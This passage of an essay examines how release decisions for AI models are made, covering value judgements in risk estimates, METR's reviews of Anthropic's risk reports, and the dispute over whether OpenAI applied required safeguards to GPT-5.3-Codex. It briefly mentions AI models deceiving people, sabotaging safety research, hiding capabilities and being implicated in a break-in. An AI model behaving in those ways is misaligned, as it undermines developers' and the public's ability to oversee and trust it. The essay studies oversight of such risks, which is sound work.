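Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is, rather than accept or reject it, and let other people decide what to do about it. The same hypothesis can matter to many decisions, and a mistake would do more harm in some than in others, so no single standard of evidence suits them all. A 95% chance that a model's safeguards will hold might be acceptable for a release to 50 vetted hospitals but not for a release to everyone.

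Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 95% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 95%, and so has again decided that the evidence is good enough. This doesn't seem to follow. A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain is telling us how confident she is, and she doesn't first have to accept a hypothesis about her own confidence.

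But forecasters can check how often it rained after they said 70%, and nobody has a record like that for new kinds of AI accident. Estimates of AI risk also depend on many earlier choices, such as which attacks to try and whether to count an ambiguous result as a failure. In 2000, the philosopher Heather Douglas described a similar case in which pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers, from a study of the chemical dioxin, reported different numbers of tumors. Counting a borderline slide as a tumor could exaggerate the danger, and not counting it could hide the danger. An official who later read the total could not see that anyone had made this choice.

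Jeffrey's approach therefore takes the largest value judgement away from the experts but leaves them with many small ones.

### Asking a reviewer for a recommendation

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, like most reviewers, gives a recommendation, which requires the judgement that Rudner described. Let q be a reviewer's confidence that the safeguards are adequate, L the harm from wrongly approving the release, and D the loss from wrongly refusing it. The expected loss is (1 − q) × L if she approves and q × D if she refuses, so approval is better when q is greater than L ÷ (L + D).

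In an invented case, two reviewers study the same tests and reach the same view of the evidence.

| | First reviewer | Second reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the safeguards are adequate | 95% | 95% |
| How much worse a wrongful approval is than a wrongful refusal | 9 times | 99 times |
| Confidence needed to approve | 90% | 99% |
| Recommendation | Release | Don't release |

An executive who saw only the recommendations would think the two reviewers disagreed about the model. He might order more tests, which wouldn't help much, or follow the reviewer he preferred.

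Jeffrey would have asked each reviewer for the probability. Paul Christiano came close to this when he published his estimates of the risk of losing control over AI. A reader who shares those estimates can still disagree with him about what level of risk is acceptable.

A bare probability has drawbacks too. An executive who wants to launch can describe a 5% chance of failure as 95% safe, and a reviewer who gave only the number has no objection on record. The number may be little more than a guess. In the invented example of an early release, halving the probability of an accident reversed the choice of someone who counted everyone's interests. Whoever picks the figure can therefore effectively make the decision. It would be better to ask the reviewer for a range of probabilities, a recommendation, and how serious she considers each kind of mistake.

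Published assessments often mix the two kinds of judgement. In its August risk report, Anthropic says that its models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment (behavior that conflicts with what the developer intends) is "low". "Unlikely" is a rough estimate of probability, but "low" compares the harm with some standard, so two people with the same estimate of the harm could disagree about whether it is low. In the same report, Anthropic raised its overall rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", although it noted that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low".

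### How far experts agree about the risk

Even with these complications, experts could settle many release decisions if they usually agreed about the size of the risk. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are a useful test of whether they do, because METR has seen evidence that the public hasn't.

In its February report, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. METR criticized the staff survey behind this claim and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the report's evidence. But it agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests suggested that the model couldn't do this work and nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field.

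METR had a lot of information to work with. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists evidence that METR also considered from an earlier review, including a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic and METR therefore reached the same answer by different routes, which is some reason to trust it.

However, METR's additional evidence appeared after Anthropic had released Opus 4.6. The lack of reports that customers had automated a field was informative only once customers were using the model. Whoever approved the release had to decide without this evidence, so the later agreement doesn't show that the evidence available at the time was good enough.

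METR also reviewed two parts of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as fairly lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but removed nothing from it. In Mowshowitz's summary, METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk was low.

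METR had much better access when it reviewed the section on automated research. It studied internal data over about 11 weeks and interviewed employees. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low. But METR thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

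A model can cross a warning threshold while the overall risk is still low, since an early warning should come before the risk is high. But a company that acts when a model crosses a threshold may have to add safeguards when a company that acts on the overall risk would not. Choosing between those rules means deciding how early to act, and someone would still have to decide that even with better measurements.

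The measurements were also uncertain. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. A company with a policy threshold of twice the earlier speed couldn't tell from that estimate whether it had crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own policy.

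Members of METR's team disagreed with one another, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. So the disagreement wasn't simply between a company and its critics. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine it.

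It is encouraging that insiders and outsiders with access to the same data mostly agreed, including about how little they knew. But they agreed only that the risk fell in the broad category of "low". Such agreement will be less useful for a model whose risk is near the limit of what anyone would accept. Readers also can't easily check it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

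### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Experts can also disagree about what a safety framework requires. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as High capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level but was "activating the associated safeguards".

Within days the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' safety commitments, alleged that OpenAI had left out some of those safeguards. The Preparedness Framework requires protections against a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the group said the High rating triggered this requirement and that OpenAI didn't appear to have met it before deployment. If so, OpenAI may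 also have broken SB 53.

OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. It said the extra protections were needed only when high cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The model had not shown such autonomy in its tests. OpenAI admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify this in the system card. Nathan Calvin responded that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have resolved any ambiguity before the release.

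A court could decide what the clause means. It is harder to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy, because OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure this. The company relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model already led the world on benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and argued that OpenAI couldn't prove the new model lacked long-range autonomy.

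OpenAI handled two similar uncertainties in opposite ways. It wasn't sure the model had High cyber capability, but it applied the rating as a precaution. It also had no definitive test for autonomy, but it treated the model as lacking it. This may have been reasonable, because the substitute tests for autonomy could have given a much clearer result than the cyber evidence did. But someone still had to decide which mistake to risk. When the Safety Advisory Group confirmed the finding, its members were also judging how much evidence was enough, whether or not they described it that way.

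No regulator or court seems to have ruled on the complaint. The California attorney general's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating. In September, Not For Private Gain still described the alleged violation as something "some have claimed". The same requirement came up again in July, after the Hugging Face break-in, when Fortune (2026) reported that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly put in place its protections against misalignment in large-scale internal use. The break-in suggests that underestimating a model's autonomy can be a serious mistake, but it involved other models, so it doesn't show that the Midas Project was right in February.

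The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that safety commitments tend to give way when they conflict with a launch. The Midas Project looks for violations, so it will find more of them than of commitments that were kept. Its stronger point is that the companies write the standards they apply, so even a completely independent expert who checked GPT-5.3-Codex would have had to use OpenAI's wording.

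### What this means for each decider

If "safe enough" is partly a question of values, executives have a good argument against leaving the whole decision to safety staff. But the same argument weakens their own claim to decide, because they are accountable for a release to shareholders and directors but not to most of the people it could harm.

Safety reviewers have good grounds to refuse a release when the evidence doesn't support the safety case. Their grounds are weaker when they accept the evidence but consider the remaining risk too high, unless someone else has told them how much risk is acceptable. Even refusing for lack of evidence requires deciding how much proof to demand. A board could set that standard in advance, which would also make it harder for an executive to dismiss a refusal as one reviewer's excessive caution.

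OpenAI's safety committee is closer to the accountable official in the traditional division of labour. Its members have a legal duty to a mission that covers everyone, but the public can't remove them. They depend on experts for the estimates. A committee that receives one agreed recommendation has little left to decide, so it should see the range of estimates and any dissent.

A licensed professional's decisions depend almost entirely on the standard they apply. A release lead who checks that staff tested the final version of a model is making a technical judgement, but the people who write the standard decide how much testing is enough. This is a better reason to put members of the public on a licensing board than their ability to notice high exam fees. They can judge how cautious the profession should be when a test is inconclusive, even though they may struggle to judge the test itself.

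Outside evaluators can check a company's estimates, and METR has shown that they can reject an argument while accepting its conclusion. But nobody has authorized METR to accept risks on the public's behalf, so a company shouldn't treat METR's judgement that a risk is low as permission to release a model.

### The people without a seat

None of these arrangements lets users or the wider public take part when a company decides on a particular release. Members of the public on a licensing board would help set the profession's standards, but they wouldn't decide on individual releases. Users have some influence, because companies watch what they buy and how they respond to new versions. But the A/B test that favoured the GPT-4o update measured whether people liked the model, and nobody asked them whether they accepted the risk to their mental health. People who never use a company's models have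 even less influence.

Elected officials give them some representation. Voters choose the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who can enforce OpenAI's agreements, and legislatures wrote the laws that companies must follow. But this accountability works mostly after a release, and it leaves out most of the world. Someone in Brazil whose bank fails after a cyberattack has no vote in California.

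A public panel could hardly review every launch, because the evidence is confidential and technical and the time is short. But views about acceptable risk probably change much more slowly than models, so a legislature could hold a public consultation every few years and then set a limit on the probability of a disaster of a given size. Reviewers would apply that limit to each model. For now, though, the limit would have little effect if experts' estimates of the same risk differed by a factor of a thousand.

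A rule about doubtful cases would be easier to apply. Lawmakers could require developers to treat a model as having a dangerous ability unless tests show that it doesn't, as Anthropic's 2025 policy did for its own thresholds. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had a reason to add the disputed safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex, because it had no definitive test for autonomy.
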